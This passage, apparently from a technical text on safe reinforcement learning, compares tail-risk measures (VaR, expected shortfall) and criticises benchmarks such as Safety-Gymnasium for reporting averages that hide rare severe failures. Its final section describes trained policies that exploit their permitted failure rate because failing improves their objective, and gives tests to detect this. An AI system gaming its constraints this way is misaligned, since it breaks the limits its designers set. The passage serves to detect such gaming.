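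With 300 observations and a heavy tail, the estimated expected shortfall may be less than half or more than three times the true value. They also prove that, in large samples with heavy tails, the relative variance of expected shortfall is 2(1 − ν)/(1 − 2ν) times that of VaR at the same ε. This ratio is always greater than 2, and it is 3.5 for the average stock in their data, where ν is about 0.3.

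In their data on American stocks from 1926 to 2014, however, expected shortfall had a smaller standard error than VaR in the shortest samples, which covered 300 days. The errors were 16% for expected shortfall and 21% for VaR at ε = 1%, and 11% and 12% at ε = 10%. They estimated these errors by resampling blocks of days from each sample, which can never produce a loss larger than the sample's worst. This probably understates the error of expected shortfall, since it was larger than VaR's in their simulations with the same sample size.

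Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a user who needs expected shortfall might as well estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant. That works for market returns with a stable tail shape, but not for a policy that an optimiser has trained under a limit on VaR. Furnace policies A and B both have a VaR of −10 degrees, but their CVaRs are 2 and 40 degrees. The same objection applies to their proposal to estimate expected shortfall at ε = 10% and multiply it by 1.5 to get VaR at 1%. This cuts the standard error from 33% to 19% in the hardest case above, but it assumes that the severity of rare outcomes can be inferred from ordinary bad ones.

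### Why a test needs fresh data

Suppose a designer has 50 versions of a policy, saved at different points in training, and all of them break the limit in 2% of runs. The designer tests each on 200 runs and keeps the one with the fewest violations. There is a 59% chance that at least one version has no violations in its test. If one does, the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 1.5% for the chosen version, although its true rate is 2%.

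The error is larger when training minimises an estimated tail directly. The optimiser compares far more than 50 policies and favours those whose tail the estimate understates, through luck or a flaw in the simulator. An extreme disturbance that never occurred in training has no effect on the estimate, so a policy that handles it badly can look as good as one that handles it well. The acceptance test of Lu and Yi uses fresh runs for this reason. If the policy fails and the designer adjusts it, the next test also needs new runs. New random seeds don't correct an error in the simulator, so the assessor also needs data from a different simulator or the real system.

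Testing on fresh data does not help if the test measures only how often failures happen. Danielsson and Zhou examine a rule that banking regulators used to check reported VaR at ε = 1%. The rule puts a bank in the green zone if its losses exceed its reported VaR on fewer than five days out of 250. They calculate that a bank whose losses have a typical heavy tail can report at least 5% less than its true VaR and still have the intended chance of being in the green zone. A bank with a heavier tail can underreport by more. The rule therefore rewards banks for taking on more tail risk, just as a chance constraint can reward a controller for severe failures.

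### What current benchmarks report

Most published benchmark scores would not reveal severe failures. The pattern goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published at OpenAI in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Every benchmark task assigns a cost of 1 to an unsafe step and 0 to a safe one. The paper reports the average reward per run, the average total cost per run, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. It defends the last measure by arguing that equal sums of costs typically mean equal risk, but concedes that this measure can't distinguish steady costs from large swings.

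Its successor is Safety-Gymnasium, which several of the experiments described earlier used. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports each method's mean reward and mean cost over 10 evaluations with several seeds, with a cost limit of 25. A policy with a cost of 25 in every run has the same mean cost as one with a cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of runs and zero in the rest. If each evaluation is a single run, a failure that happens in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the 10.

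The tables include an unconstrained method, PPO, for comparison. In the Ant velocity task, PPO's average cost is 944, compared with 5 for a version with a multiplier. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, so this is strong evidence that speeding became much rarer, but it doesn't show how fast the robot went when it did speed.

Other evaluations have similar gaps. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) calculates all its measures from average reward and cost. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) counts a policy as safe if its accumulated cost is below the target. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports the share of steps that are unsafe. *CRAX* (2026) also reports the average overshoot of the cost budget during training. This measure reflects how long and how far a method was over budget while it learned, but not how the cost varied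 between runs of the final policy.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report the average cost of the worst 10% of runs and call a policy tail-safe if that average is within the budget. Eckel and colleagues report a tail average for the worst half of 100 runs after training. These figures would flag the policy with a cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of runs, but they could miss rarer disasters, because a cost of 1,000 in one run in a thousand adds only 10 to the average of the worst 10%.

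If the cost doesn't reflect how severe a violation is, no statistic computed from it can recover that severity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tail measures for systems whose failures lie in the tail, and lists the largest cost at any step as a safety measure. With a 0/1 cost, that maximum is 1 after any violation, large or small. Researchers who use these benchmarks can measure severity by recording the robot's speed or its depth inside a hazard during evaluation, which requires no change to the training.

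### Signs that a policy exploits its permitted failures

The records from the test can also show whether the policy fails because of noise or because failing improves its objective. Several patterns should make an assessor suspicious:

- The violation rate stays close to ε and follows it up and down when the designer retrains with other values.
- Violating runs score better on the objective than safe ones, as they did for the vehicle of Schmid and colleagues that stayed at the start.
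- There are many large violations and few small ones, with a gap in between.
- The policy reduces its effort to stay safe shortly before a violation, or stops trying to return to safety afterwards.
- The assessor can predict from the first few observations which runs will fail, and those are the runs in which safety costs most.

None of these is proof, because any binding constraint brings the violation rate close to ε, and the largest disturbances may cause the largest violations because no controller could handle them. The assessor can check whether the violations were avoidable by restarting the simulator shortly before each one, with the same disturbances, and switching to the safest policy available. If that policy usually avoids the violation or makes it much smaller, the original policy could have done so too. The assessor can then compare the two policies' rewards from the restart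 onwards to see how much the original gained by failing.
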